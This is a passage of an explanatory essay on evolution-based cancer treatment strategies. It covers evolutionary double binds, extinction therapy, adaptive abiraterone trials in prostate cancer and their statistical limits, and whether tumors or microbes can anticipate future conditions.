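Oncologists call this kind of trap an evolutionary double bind, in which resistance to one treatment makes the cells more vulnerable to another. The idea comes from desert rodents, which hide from owls under bushes, where snakes hunt them. Staňková and colleagues also call it a "sucker's gambit". They suggest that for many cancers the best chance of a cure may come with the second treatment, after the first has left a small population of cells that all resist it in the same way.

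In *Evolutionary Double-Bind Treatment Using Radiation Therapy and Natural Killer Cell-Based Immunotherapy*, Luddy, West and colleagues (2025) measured a double bind in prostate cancer cells. Radiation kills cells by breaking their DNA, but it also makes the survivors display more of the surface proteins that natural killer cells, a type of immune cell, use to recognize their targets. The researchers compared cells that had become resistant over thirty doses of radiation with otherwise similar, sensitive cells that had received none. They grew the two kinds together in various proportions, added natural killer cells and fitted a model of competition to the cell counts. In the model's units, the natural killer cells killed resistant cells at a rate of 0.056 and sensitive cells at 0.031.

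Radiation followed by natural killer cells controlled the mixed cultures better than either treatment alone, but the trap may explain only part of that benefit. Radiation also made the sensitive cells easier for the immune cells to kill. After radiation, the estimated kill rates were 0.095 for resistant cells and 0.087 for sensitive ones, a difference much smaller than the uncertainty in either number. The experiment did not test the reverse order, so its results don't show how much the order mattered.

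Without treatment, the resistant cells grew about 12% faster than the sensitive cells but reached a lower maximum number. A double bind can therefore work even if resistant cells don't divide more slowly, which the constant-dose models assume they do, because the second treatment attacks them directly.

A double bind can work better when the treatments are given together than when they are given in sequence. Emond, West and colleagues (2026), in *A novel combination therapy for ER+ breast cancer suppresses drug resistance*, screened 37 drugs against breast cancer cells that had evolved resistance to chemotherapy. The most promising was disulfiram, a drug for alcoholism, which harmed the resistant cells more than the sensitive ones. They then grew both kinds of cell together in small three-dimensional clusters. Some clusters received chemotherapy and disulfiram together, and others switched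 between the two every week or every two weeks. Giving both drugs together reduced the number of cells more than any alternating schedule.

If the two drugs work best together, the physician does not need the cells to be myopic. Chemotherapy suppresses the sensitive cells while disulfiram suppresses the resistant ones, so neither trait protects a cell, even briefly. The main reason to give the drugs in sequence is that a patient may not tolerate both at once, which experiments on cells in a dish cannot test.

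In the same experiments, the first step of the double bind failed in one of the two cell lines. Sensitive cells outcompeted resistant ones even under chemotherapy, so chemotherapy did not produce the resistant population that disulfiram was supposed to attack. Alternating schedules worked better there when they began with disulfiram, the opposite of the order the double bind suggests. This may be because the clusters contained resistant cells from the start.

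A double bind can also fail if the physician switches drugs at the wrong time. The model in *Cancer Evolvability Determines Therapy Outcomes* (2026) has a "cure window" for the switch. Before the window, too few cells have evolved the resistance that makes them vulnerable, and after it, some resistant lineages escape.

### Whether evolution repeats itself

A trap also depends on the first drug producing the same weakness each time. Nichol, Rutter and colleagues (2019), in *Antibiotic collateral sensitivity is contingent on the repeatability of evolution*, tested this in bacteria, which evolve quickly enough to rerun the process many times. "Collateral sensitivity" is the weakness that a double bind exploits. Its opposite is cross-resistance, in which resistance to one drug also protects against another.

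Nichol and colleagues grew 60 populations of *E. coli* with the antibiotic cefotaxime for ten days, then tested them against eight other antibiotics. The populations responded differently, and collateral sensitivity was rare. The team looked for mutations in 12 of the populations. One had a mutation that came with greater sensitivity to three of the other drugs, while the remaining 11 showed either cross-resistance to those drugs or no significant change.

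The team also simulated evolution under 15 antibiotics, using measured growth rates for bacteria with different combinations of four mutations. Of the 225 ordered pairs of drugs, 28 always produced collateral sensitivity and 94 always produced cross-resistance. Another 88 could produce either, depending on which mutations happened to arise first. If a researcher ran this simulated experiment once and picked a pair that showed collateral sensitivity, the pair would have, on average, a 51% chance of producing cross-resistance in a new run.

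A trap would then work at most 49% of the time. That is enough in the two-move example if a failed trap scores 4, but not if it scores 0. Even in the better case, about half the patients would do worse than under containment.

Tumors may be more predictable than these bacteria in one respect, because the resistant lineages may exist before treatment, as they did in the colorectal tumor that Oliveira and colleagues treated with targeted drugs. A physician who could find those cells might predict which lineage would take over. But Oliveira and colleagues found that cells with the same genetic makeup can become resistant in several ways, so identifying that lineage may not reveal its weakness. Nichol and colleagues point to an earlier experiment in which exposing leukemia cells to bosutinib sometimes raised and sometimes lowered their sensitivity to another drug, cabozantinib. A change of a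 single DNA letter accounted for the difference.

Researchers are still looking for ways to steer tumors despite this problem. *Exploiting collateral sensitivity in the evolution of resistance to tyrosine kinase inhibitors* (2025) applies the idea to soft tissue sarcomas. Doctors have controlled some lung cancers for long periods by giving one kinase inhibitor (a drug that blocks growth signals) after another, but this has worked less well in sarcomas. *Dynamic collateral sensitivity profiles highlight opportunities and challenges for optimizing antibiotic treatments* (2025) acknowledges that the effects often fail to repeat in bacteria, but points to methods from control theory that may counter the randomness or even use it.

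### Striking again before the tumor recovers

A double bind works only after resistant cells have spread, when the second drug can exploit them. In extinction therapy, the physician tries to act before they spread. A "first strike" shrinks the tumor as far as possible, and a "second strike" with a different drug follows while few cells remain. Small populations are fragile because they have less genetic variety from which resistance could arise, and because a lineage of only a few cells can die out by chance. Some cancer cells may also grow poorly when they have few neighbors, which ecologists call an Allee effect.

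Patil, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing evolutionary rescue in cancer using two-strike therapy*, modeled a tumor with four types of cell: sensitive to both drugs, resistant to only the first, resistant to only the second, and resistant to both. After the switch to the second drug, only cells resistant to it can save the tumor. But before the switch, the first drug kills the cells that are resistant to only the second. Selection cannot anticipate the switch, so it helps the physician by removing cells that the tumor will soon need.

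The chance that the tumor dies out is approximately

*P* = e^(−*n*),

where *n* is the expected number of lineages that could survive the second drug and also avoid dying out by chance. If *n* is 1, the chance of a cure is about 37%. A 95% chance requires *n* to be about 0.05.

The best time to switch drugs is close to the point at which the tumor is smallest. Switching much earlier leaves too many cells resistant to the second drug alive, while switching much later gives cells resistant to the first drug time to multiply and more opportunities to acquire resistance to the second as well. Patil and colleagues found that switching slightly late was better than switching slightly early under most of the conditions they tested. In an earlier model by Gatenby and colleagues, it was better to switch while the tumor was still shrinking. Patil and colleagues attribute the difference largely to a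 strong Allee effect in that model, because of which a small further reduction in the tumor could make extinction certain.

Doctors normally change drugs only when they can see the tumor growing again, which in the model is too late. At the best time to switch, the tumor is probably too small to detect, so doctors have to act on a prediction and replace a drug that appears to be working perfectly.

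Dabi, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary rescue model informs strategies for driving cancer cell populations to extinction*, simulated the same strategy in populations of about a million cells. In more than 97% of the runs in which the cancer recovered, cells resistant to the second drug were already present at the switch. When the switch came at the best time and no such cells were present, the cancer died out in 99% of runs. When they were present but made up no more than 0.1% of the population, it died out in only 6%. Dabi and colleagues note that their simulated populations were too small to include the very low frequencies of resistant cells that may occur in real tumors, so those tumors may be less sensitive to a few resistant cells.

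Tumor size is a more serious limit. In a version of Patil and colleagues' model without competition between cells, two strikes had a 95% chance of eliminating a tumor only if it had no more than about 7 million cells when treatment began. With a single drug, that limit was a thousand to ten thousand times lower. In their main model, the chance never exceeded 40% for tumors above 100 million cells. The patient tumors that Bozic and colleagues modeled had at least a billion cells, so two strikes would be unlikely to cure those patients, although Patil and colleagues expect that further strikes would help with larger tumors.

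The best biological example is acute lymphoblastic leukemia, the most common childhood cancer. *Harnessing the extinction vortex against acute lymphoblastic leukemia* (Chen, Murphy and colleagues, 2025) describes its standard treatment as extinction therapy, though the doctors who developed it did not always think of it that way. Treatment begins with four to six weeks of several drugs at once, after which about 95% of patients are in complete remission. Without waiting for a relapse, doctors then spend several months giving sequences of drugs that work in different ways, followed by two to three years of treatment at lower doses. At St. Jude, a children's hospital in Tennessee, the share of patients who achieved long-term remission or cure rose from less than 10% in 1962–1966 to more than 90% in 2000–2017.

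These figures do not show how much of the improvement came from switching drugs early. New drugs also became available over those decades, and doctors combined drugs within each phase. Three small trials are now testing multi-strike treatment in other cancers.

The two drugs also have to be different enough that resistance to one does not protect the tumor from the other. Using both early could leave the physician with fewer options if the tumor survives. However, *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer*, a 2026 review for clinicians, points out that if each switch comes before resistance develops, the physician may still be able to return to the earlier drugs to try to contain the tumor.

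### Probing the tumor with short doses

All these strategies depend on knowing which cells a tumor contains. A biopsy samples only part of a tumor, and a scan shows its size but not its makeup. Staňková and colleagues suggest giving short pulses of different drugs and measuring how the tumor responds to each.

They illustrate this with simulated prostate cancer. Most cells need androgens, the hormones that androgen deprivation therapy removes. Others resist that therapy with the help of CYP17A1, an enzyme involved in making androgens. The drug abiraterone targets these cells. A third group does not depend on androgens. The physician tracks the tumor by measuring prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein in the blood.

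In one simulated patient, a pulse of androgen deprivation lowers PSA from 1.0 to 0.5. Once PSA returns to 1.0, a pulse of abiraterone lowers it to 0.7. The physician concludes that most of the cells depend on androgens from the body, and can treat the tumor with androgen deprivation, pausing treatment to let those cells compete with the resistant ones. In another patient, androgen deprivation lowers PSA only to 0.6, but abiraterone lowers it to 0.5. This indicates a larger group of cells with the enzyme, so the physician plans a schedule that uses both drugs.

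The first treatment cycles thus kill cells and also give the physician information for planning later cycles. But the readings can be ambiguous. If a pulse halves PSA, it may have killed half the cells and left the rest unharmed, or it may have partly affected all of them. The two kinds of tumor would need different treatment. Each pulse also favors cells that resist it, so repeated pulses change the mixture of cells the physician is trying to measure.

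Staňková and colleagues mention a way to avoid this. Focused ultrasound can make tumor cells release molecules into the blood, and in a preclinical study these molecules accurately reflected the mix of cells in the tumor. With either kind of probe, the physician assumes that the tumor will not change its response to mislead them. That assumption is safe for cells but might not be for other opponents.

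### Planning longer sequences by computer

With several drugs, doses and tests, a physician could not work through every possible sequence by hand. Sandholm suggested representing treatment as a game tree, a branching diagram of every possible move and reply. Its branches would represent the physician's choices, changes in the disease and chance events, such as errors in test results. An algorithm would then produce a contingency plan that specified what to do after each possible result. Sandholm made this proposal in 2015 and said that researchers still had to build such a model for a real disease and test the resulting plans on cells in a laboratory.

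In *Sequential Planning for Steering Immune System Adaptation*, Kroer and Sandholm (2016) ran the first computer experiments. They tried to steer T cells, a type of immune cell, in an existing simulator already calibrated against laboratory data. T cells can develop into effector cells, which attack threats, or regulatory cells, which restrain those attacks. More effector cells could help a patient with cancer, while more regulatory cells could help a patient whose immune system is attacking the body.

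The simulated cell had 59 components, each either on or off. At each step, the planner could raise each of four signals, lower it or leave it alone, which gives 3⁴ = 81 possible actions. The planner could see the state of only two proteins before choosing its next action. To find a good plan, the algorithm ran the simulator thousands of times, returning more often to actions that had scored well while still trying others.

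For regulatory cells, two-step plans scored higher than the best single step, and three-step plans scored higher still. One successful two-step plan first activated the signaling protein TGFβ and inhibited another, IL-2, then set the stimulation of the cell's main receptor to high after the cell had settled. The advantage of a third step depended on the scoring formula. When Kroer and Sandholm removed one of the formula's five proteins, two steps were enough to reach the highest average score.

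For effector cells, a single-step plan achieved the maximum possible score. Longer plans scored slightly lower because the algorithm had many more possibilities to search and took longer to find the simple solution.

The experiments show that the order of treatments can matter, but they did not test Sandholm's idea of a trap. The T cells changed state in response to signals, and there were no competing lineages for selection to act on. The planner needed only a simulator that reproduced the cells' responses and did not rely on their inability to look ahead. Kroer and Sandholm noted that nobody had yet applied techniques for exploiting limited foresight to a biological opponent, and they left tests of their own plans in real cells to future work.

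## Have trials shown that leading the tumor helps patients?

The main evidence from patients comes from one small trial in prostate cancer. Its patients went more than twice as long before their cancer progressed as patients on standard treatment, but the researchers did not assign treatments at random. Larger randomized trials are under way but have not reported results. In these trials, doctors adjust a drug according to a fixed rule, so a success would show that the rule works but not that doctors had to anticipate how the tumor would respond.

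### Stopping a drug while it still works

Men whose prostate cancer has spread usually start with treatment that cuts testosterone to very low levels. If the cancer grows anyway, doctors call it castration-resistant. They can then add abiraterone, which blocks androgen production, including by the tumor. *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017) reports that with standard dosing, the cancer progresses on scans after a median of about 16.5 months.

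These researchers, at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, ran a trial (NCT02415621) in which patients took abiraterone only part of the time. Each patient took the usual full dose until his PSA had fallen by more than half, stopped until it returned to its level before treatment, and then repeated the cycle. Testosterone suppression continued throughout. During a pause, the sensitive cells should grow back and compete with the resistant ones, so the drug still works when the patient restarts it. Oncologists call this approach adaptive therapy.

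The 2017 report covered the first 11 patients, only two of whom had progressed. To be cautious, the researchers treated the other nine as if they had progressed on the day of writing, and estimated a median time to progression of at least 27 months. *Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) compared 17 patients with 16 men who had taken abiraterone continuously at the same hospital.

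| | Adaptive (17 patients) | Continuous (16 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Median time to progression | 33.5 months | 14.3 months |
| Median survival | 58.5 months | 31.3 months |
| Still without progression in the 2022 report | 4 | 0 |
| Still alive in the 2022 report | 7 | 0 |
| Average share of time on abiraterone | 54% | 100% |

The gap in time to progression is slightly larger than the one Salvioli and colleagues quote, about 30 months against 14. The adaptive group also used just over half as much of the drug, and an economic analysis of the trial estimated the saving at $70,000 per patient per year. That saving would be worthwhile even if the pauses in treatment didn't delay resistance, provided they did no harm.

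The hazard ratio for death was 0.41, meaning that at any given time the risk of dying in the adaptive group was about 41% of the risk in the other group. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.20 to 0.83, so the data are compatible with anything from a very large benefit to a modest one. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but this interval corresponds to a p-value of about 0.014, which makes the survival result less certain than the reported value suggests.

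### Why 33 patients cannot settle the question

Zhang and colleagues found the comparison group by searching the hospital's records for men who met the trial's entry requirements but had chosen continuous treatment. As in the adaptive group, every man's PSA had fallen by more than half on abiraterone. The two groups were similar in age, in PSA before treatment and in how abnormal their cancer cells looked under a microscope.

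The groups could still have differed in ways nobody recorded. A man who agrees to stop a drug that is working may be healthier, or have a slower cancer, than a man who declines. A p-value doesn't account for such differences, because it measures how often chance would produce a gap this large between groups that were otherwise alike. Random assignment would solve the problem, because a patient's health and preferences could not influence which treatment he received.

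The groups also may not have overlapped fully in time. The 2017 report already used a comparison group of 16, while the adaptive group kept enrolling until January 2019. Men who joined later may have had access to newer treatments once abiraterone failed, which would lengthen their survival whether or not the pauses helped.

The definition of progression favors the adaptive group too. If a patient's scan showed growth during a pause, he restarted abiraterone, and if the tumor then shrank, he returned to the cycles. Only growth while he was taking the drug ended his time in the trial. A man on continuous treatment could not restart the drug in this way, because any growth occurred while he was already taking it. This definition makes sense for learning how long abiraterone remains useful, but it means that the two medians do not measure quite the same thing, a problem that comparing survival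 avoids.

Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, criticized the 2017 report on similar grounds. The report omitted several blood measurements that help predict how patients on abiraterone will fare, including lactate dehydrogenase, alkaline phosphatase and hemoglobin. It also compared the 11 patients with 546 from an earlier large trial, even though the 11 had all responded to abiraterone before enrolling and the 546 had not yet taken it. Mistry concluded that there was still no evidence that adaptive dosing was better, and that patients should stay on continuous treatment until a randomized trial showed otherwise.

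The researchers conceded much of this in *Response to Mistry* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2021), where they called the questions legitimate and both comparison groups imperfect. They said they had added the group of 16 because the large trial included men who did not respond to the drug. They also published each patient's PSA, tumor grade and sites of metastasis, and said that hemoglobin was above 10 in both groups. They could not compare lactate dehydrogenase, because doctors had not routinely measured it in the men on continuous treatment, and they gave no figures for alkaline phosphatase.

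The 2022 results resolve the concern that 11 patients and two progressions were too few to go on, but Mistry's main objection still stands because the comparison group is the same. The 19-month difference in the median is large enough that hidden differences between the groups would have to be considerable to explain all of it, though they could easily explain part of it.

### The trials that followed

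Zhang and colleagues had planned a randomized trial to confirm their findings, but by then doctors had begun giving abiraterone earlier, before the cancer became resistant to testosterone suppression. The Moffitt group moved on to an adaptive trial in patients at that earlier stage. *Adaptive therapy trials for metastatic prostate cancer* (Zhang, October 2025) still presented the benefit of evolution-based treatment as a hypothesis.

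Researchers in Australia, New Zealand and the Netherlands started a randomized trial called ANZadapt (NCT05393791). The Dutch registry entry, Onderzoek met Mensen's *Phase II randomised controlled trial of patient-specific adaptive versus continuous Abiraterone* (2022), describes the same rule used at Moffitt, applied to either abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide. Half the patients follow the rule and half take the drug continuously. The main outcome is the time until treatment fails while the patient is on the drug, so tumor growth during a pause may again not count as failure. The trial also measures survival, quality of life and cost.

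The plan was for 168 men, according to the Anticancer Fund's *Adaptive therapy in metastatic prostate cancer*, rather than the "nearly 200" that Salvioli and colleagues mention. A standard formula shows what a trial of this size can detect. For an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial with two equal groups needs about

31.4/(ln *h*)²

events, where *h* is the hazard ratio and an event here is a treatment failure. If *h* is 0.41, as it was for survival at Moffitt, about 40 failures are enough. If *h* is 0.7, which would still be a useful benefit, the trial needs about 250 failures, more than it has patients. ANZadapt should therefore detect a benefit as large as the one at Moffitt, but it could miss a moderate one.

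ANZadapt, which the Australian and New Zealand group ANZUP runs with Leiden University Medical Center, was recruiting during the year to March 2026, according to ANZUP's *Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026). ANZUP's trial page, *ANZadapt*, now lists it as in follow-up. The Dutch hospitals may still be enrolling patients, since Find Trial's *Comparing treatment strategies for advanced prostate cancer*, a registry copy from June 2026, lists every site as recruiting.

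Even a clear result from ANZadapt would not apply directly to many of today's patients. The trial excludes men who have already taken abiraterone, enzalutamide or a similar drug, and doctors now often give these drugs as part of the first treatment for metastatic disease.

Another randomized trial, ACTOv (NCT05080556), varies the dose of a chemotherapy drug in ovarian cancer that has returned. According to Mukherjee and Lockley's *Study protocol for Adaptive ChemoTherapy for Ovarian cancer (ACTOv)* (2024), the patients are women whose high-grade serous or endometrioid cancer came back at least six months after they began their last cycle of platinum-based chemotherapy. (Endometrioid tumors of this kind grow in the ovary or nearby tissue but resemble the lining of the womb.) The control group receives a standard dose of carboplatin every three weeks. In the adaptive group, doctors change the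 dose as CA125, a blood protein used to track the tumor, rises or falls. Clinical Trials Finder's *Adaptive ChemoTherapy for Ovarian Cancer* gives a start date of May 2023 and a target of 80 participants, and still listed the trial as recruiting in May 2026.

ACTOv builds on laboratory work by Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025), published in *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*. When nutrients were scarce, resistant cells that had to compete with sensitive ones grew more slowly and died more often. Mice on adaptive carboplatin lived longer and had fewer side effects than mice on standard treatment, according to *Adaptive therapy shows promise in fighting drug-resistant cancer*, published by the Anticancer Fund, which helps fund the trial.

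Salvioli and colleagues also list two trials of extinction therapy, which switches drugs while few cancer cells remain. A trial of this kind, such as NCT04388839, would come closer to testing anticipation, because the doctor has to change a drug that still appears to be working. The other trial they list, NCT04343365, seems to be a different kind of study. Zhang and colleagues describe it as an "evolutionary tumor board" at Moffitt, in which mathematicians and evolutionary biologists join the doctors discussing a patient. The team simulates how the patient's cancer will develop and later compares the prediction with what happened. This tests whether the forecasts are accurate, which neither ANZadapt nor ACTOv does.

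### Does a doctor who follows a fixed rule lead?

Wölfl and colleagues do not count a physician who follows a preset pausing rule as a player in the game, so by their standard the doctors in the Moffitt trial were not leading the tumor. This seems right about the doctors, who compared each PSA reading with two thresholds. Doing so required no forecast and no knowledge of how cancer cells compete. Any anticipation happened earlier, when the researchers used simulations to design the rule, so the researchers could count as leaders even if the doctors do not.

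It is less clear how well the researchers foresaw the tumors' response. Their original model assumed that sensitive cells suppress resistant ones about twice as strongly as the reverse. It predicted that resistant cells would eventually take over, after anywhere from 2 to 20 cycles, a range so wide that most outcomes would fit it. Zhang and colleagues later fitted a simpler version to the patients' PSA records and estimated the ratio at about six. At that ratio, the resistant cells almost disappear after three or four well-timed cycles, and control could in theory last indefinitely. If the new estimate is correct, the rule worked better in some patients than its designers had reason to expect.

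The new estimate is uncertain too. PSA reflects the total number of cancer cells, so Zhang and colleagues had to use the model to infer how many were resistant. They also used the fitted model to conclude that every man on continuous treatment would have done better with pauses. That is weak evidence, because they fitted the model to the same men and built in the assumption that sensitive cells hold resistant ones back. A colleague of theirs calls the 2017 model "severely flawed in its assumptions" in an essay on the website Mathematical Oncology.

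The trial also did not use the stopping rule that worked better in the model's simulations, where the tumor stayed under control longer if patients stopped the drug after PSA had fallen by only 20%. The researchers chose 50% as a compromise, since a smaller fall would have meant more tests and clinic visits. Patients often stopped even later because the doctors waited for scans to confirm the response. Some were still taking abiraterone when their PSA was below a tenth of its starting level.

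The design of the rule may matter, however. An earlier randomized trial compared continuous testosterone suppression with a schedule that included pauses, and neither did better. Zhang and colleagues argue that the pauses came too late. Patients first had eight months of treatment and could stop only if their PSA had dropped below 4, which in the simulations left almost no sensitive cells to compete with the resistant ones. If they are right, someone who understood the competition between these cells could have predicted that the schedule would fail. But they offered this explanation after the result was known, and a trial that compares a single pausing rule with continuous treatment cannot test it.

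### How to test for foresight

Researchers could test the designers' foresight simply by comparing pausing rules. They could randomly assign patients to stop the drug after PSA falls by 20%, 50% or 80%, and restart it in every group when PSA returns to its original level. The model predicts that control will last longest with the 20% rule and shortest with the 80% rule. If patients did equally well with all three rules, or best with the 80% rule, pauses might still be useful, but the designers' explanation of why they work would be doubtful.

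Testing whether a doctor gains by anticipating an individual tumor requires a different comparison. Suppose all patients have the same blood tests and scans, at the same intervals, and can receive the same two drugs. A computer fits the same model to each patient's first treatment cycle and recommends what to do next. For one group, it chooses the best treatment for the tumor's current mixture of cells, as if that mixture would not change. For another, it also predicts how each option would change the mixture over the following months and takes later treatments into account. Both groups would receive tailored treatment and probably spend time off the drugs, so if the second group lived longer, foresight would be the likely reason. A third group, treated by the 50% rule, would show whether either kind of tailoring improves on a fixed rule.

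Some of the groundwork exists. *Mathematical Biomarkers of Adaptive Therapy Outcomes in Prostate Cancer* (Maini, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) applied a model of sensitive and resistant cells to existing records from 40 men on intermittent testosterone suppression and 13 on adaptive abiraterone. The trials behind those records were not randomized, so the records can help show whether a model predicts a patient's course, but not whether acting on the prediction helps.

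A trial comparing anticipation of resistance with reaction to it might have to be large. In the constant-dose model, a physician who only reacted to resistance obtained nearly all the available benefit, so the difference could be small. If anticipation reduced the rate of progression by a fifth, the trial would need about 630 progressions for that comparison alone, according to the formula above. Checking the model's forecasts first, as the tumor board at Moffitt does, would take far fewer resources. If the model predicts a patient's next cycle no better than assuming it will resemble the last one, there is little point in running the larger trial.

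## Is it true that cancer cannot anticipate treatment?

Cancer cells cannot prepare for a drug just because a doctor plans to prescribe it. They can still survive a drug that is new to them through luck or a quick reaction. A cell lineage that repeatedly goes through the same sequence of conditions can also evolve to respond to the next step before it arrives. Biologists have watched this happen in yeast, but it is unclear whether a tumor could do it during treatment.

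### What natural selection can respond to

Natural selection changes a population only through differences in how well its members survive and reproduce in the conditions they meet. A treatment that a doctor has only planned creates no such differences. Two patients could have identical tumors with identical histories, while one doctor plans to switch to drug A next month and the other to drug B. Those plans cannot make the tumors differ today, because nothing that depends on the plans has reached the cells.

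Cancer cells may still be ready for next month's treatment if it resembles an earlier one. Staňková and colleagues allow for this when they write that the cells cannot adapt to future conditions that "differ from current or prior circumstances".

The two tumors also help to distinguish foresight from insurance, in which cells prepare in case one of several dangers arrives, usually at some disadvantage to themselves. Cells with foresight would prepare for drug A in one patient and drug B in the other, whereas cells with insurance would make the same preparations in both.

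### Surviving a drug for the first time

The model by Bozic and colleagues showed that random mutations alone can produce resistant cells in a large tumor, whether or not the patient is ever treated. The presence of these cells before treatment therefore need not reflect foresight or insurance.

Persister cells look more like a form of preparation. A persister has no resistance mutation, but it survives a dose that kills almost all the cells around it, and it becomes sensitive again after the drug is gone. In *Diverse drug-resistance mechanisms can emerge from drug-tolerant cancer persister cells* (2016), researchers grew a population from a single lung cancer cell, so its cells were genetically very similar, and treated it with the drug erlotinib at about 100 times the concentration that inhibits these cells by half. A small fraction survived, in line with an earlier estimate of about 0.5%.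 *Induction of Multiple Alternative Mitogenic Signaling Pathways* (2024) reports a similar figure for a related drug, with about 500 small colonies from 100,000 cells after 50 days.

Persisters that exist before treatment could be a form of insurance, while those induced by the drug are a reaction to it. In *A modified fluctuation-test framework characterizes the population dynamics and mutation rate*, Russo, Pompei and colleagues (2022) tried to distinguish the two in colorectal cancer. They grew cells in more than 400 separate wells, then treated them with targeted drugs for three weeks.

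If persisters arise before treatment and pass on their tolerance when they divide, the number of survivors will vary widely between wells, because the first persister will appear early in some wells and leave many descendants, but appear late or not at all in others. If the drug instead gives every cell the same small chance of becoming a persister, the number will vary much less. Russo and colleagues found the smaller variation.

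That result alone doesn't rule out cells that switch in and out of a tolerant state at random before treatment. But the team also fitted a model to the death rate of treated cells, and it matched the data best when it assumed there were no persisters at the start. Most persisters in these experiments therefore seem to have formed in response to the drug, although the team had not directly observed cells switching.

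Other cancers may differ. *Inheritable cell-states shape drug-persister correlations and population dynamics in cancer cells* (2025) describes evidence that persisters come from a few slow-dividing or resting cells in untreated populations, but says many questions about their origins remain unresolved.

### Insurance against an uncertain future

Bet-hedging is a strategy in which one genotype produces several kinds of offspring, so that some will survive whatever happens. Beaumont, Gallie and colleagues saw it evolve in bacteria kept in changing conditions, in a 2009 experiment described in a press release from the Max Planck Institute for Chemical Ecology. Its evolution depended on earlier mutations in the same lineage, according to The Scientist's *Genetic steps to adaptation*.

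A hypothetical example shows why such insurance can be worthwhile even though it slows growth. Suppose one strain of bacteria keeps 1% of its cells dormant, and another keeps none. Dormant cells do not multiply, so the first strain grows 1% less in a normal season. Occasionally, a poison kills 99.99% of the active cells but spares the dormant ones, leaving the first strain with about 100 times as many survivors as the second. In the long run, the first strain does better as long as the poison comes more often than about once in 460 seasons.

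The dormant cells are present whether or not poison comes. Their number can reflect how often disaster struck the lineage in the past, but not whether disaster will strike next. A tumor that has never been exposed to a drug cannot have evolved protection against that drug in particular. It might have evolved protection against shortages of oxygen or nutrients, and slow-dividing cells that survive a shortage may also survive some drugs.

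### Mutating faster under stress

Some cancer cells mutate faster during treatment. Russo and colleagues measured the increase by placing colorectal cancer cells in 1,920 wells, letting them multiply to about 20,000 cells per well, and then treating them continuously. A few resistant colonies appeared within four weeks, probably from mutants that already existed. Others appeared after ten weeks or more, in wells where only persisters had remained.

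The team estimated from the number and timing of these colonies that persisters acquired resistance mutations at 7 to 50 times the daily rate of untreated cells. At the untreated rate, the cells in a single well would typically have needed more than 100 to 1,000 weeks to become resistant.

Part of the explanation may be that treated cells reduce their DNA repair and rely more on enzymes that copy DNA inaccurately. Fahrer (2020), in *Switching off DNA repair*, describes this as a temporary, controlled response similar to one in single-celled organisms. But the response does not control which mutations occur. A higher mutation rate makes both resistance and harmful errors more likely.

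The measurements come from cell lines. Russo and colleagues also acknowledge another study that found little effect on the total number of mutations in protein-coding genes. They reply that the increase may be brief and limited to a small group of cells, in which case analysis of a whole tumor would miss it.

If the response is real, a physician could plan for it. Russo and colleagues combined targeted treatment with a drug that blocks REV1, one of the inaccurate copying enzymes. Adding the drug delayed or prevented resistance in three cell lines, although they ran the experiment only once in each.

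Selection can also favor cells that are better at evolving. Wölfl and colleagues give the example of hyper-mutators, cells with unusually high mutation rates. Suppose 1% of a tumor's cells are hyper-mutators that mutate 100 times as fast as the rest. The hyper-mutators will produce about half of the new resistant cells. If a drug then kills all the sensitive cells, hyper-mutators will make up about half of the surviving tumor. The drug selects for resistance, and the high mutation rate spreads because the same cells carry both traits.

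The surviving tumor will probably also develop resistance to the next drug sooner, even though no cell anticipated that drug. A physician planning a sequence of treatments has to count this as a disadvantage of the first one.

### Bacteria and yeast that respond in advance

*E. coli* often moves from cool surroundings into a mammal's mouth, where it warms up, and then into the gut, where oxygen is scarce. Rising temperature is therefore a sign that oxygen will soon fall. In *Predictive Behavior Within Microbial Genetic Networks*, Tagkopoulos, Liu and Tavazoie (2008) warmed the bacteria from 25°C to 37°C while keeping oxygen high, and the bacteria still turned down genes for using oxygen. Across the genome, their response to losing oxygen correlated more strongly with their response to warming (0.39) than with their responses to osmotic stress (0.11) or ultraviolet light (−0.06).

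To test whether the link was an unavoidable feature of the cell's chemistry, the researchers reversed the natural pattern, raising oxygen 40 minutes after each rise in temperature. In fewer than 100 generations, the bacteria were growing over 50% faster in the warm, oxygen-rich phase. The correlation between the two responses, measured 44 minutes after warming, fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Evolution could therefore weaken the link, which suggests that the link had been useful under the natural pattern.

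Mitchell, Romano and colleagues (2009), in *Adaptive prediction of environmental changes by microorganisms*, found one-way responses in *E. coli*, which meets lactose in the gut before it meets maltose, another sugar. Mitchell's doctoral thesis, *Adaptive Environmental Conditioning* (2009), reports that lactose partly switches on the genes for digesting maltose, but maltose does not switch on the gene for digesting lactose. Bacteria that had first grown on lactose then grew slightly better on maltose. In bacteria that had spent 500 generations with lactose but no maltose, the maltose genes responded much more weakly to lactose, although the bacteria could still digest maltose.

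Yeast showed a larger benefit. During winemaking, yeast meets heat and alcohol before it meets oxidative stress, damage from reactive forms of oxygen. In Mitchell's experiments, mild heat followed by mild exposure to alcohol raised the yeast's survival 58-fold under severe oxidative stress.

In these cases the natural pattern was ancient, but *Adaptive Prediction Emerges Over Short Evolutionary Time Scales* (2017) reports that yeast can also evolve a response to a new pattern. Every ten generations, the researchers gave yeast a harmless dose of caffeine, followed by a toxin. Within 50 to 150 generations, or about 5 to 15 cycles, caffeine had begun to trigger protection against the toxin.

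Nivedita, Aitchison and Baliga (2021), in *Autophagy as a Mechanism for Adaptive Prediction-Mediated Emergence of Drug Resistance*, later studied how the protection worked. The toxin dose killed about 80% of ordinary cells. In the evolved yeast, caffeine triggered autophagy, a process in which cells recycle their own parts and grow more slowly. In nearly all the populations, yeast with greater overall resistance to the toxin eventually replaced yeast that relied on the caffeine signal.

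Mitchell had tried something similar with *E. coli*, but after 113 cycles of maltose followed by heat shock, maltose gave the bacteria no detectable protection. Instead, they had become more resistant to heat at all times. The experiments' designs may explain the different results. Yeast can easily resist the toxin by losing the ability to make uracil, a building block of RNA, so the yeast researchers included a period without uracil in every cycle to remove those mutants. Mitchell's experiment had no step that selected against permanent heat resistance.

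### How far evolution can learn

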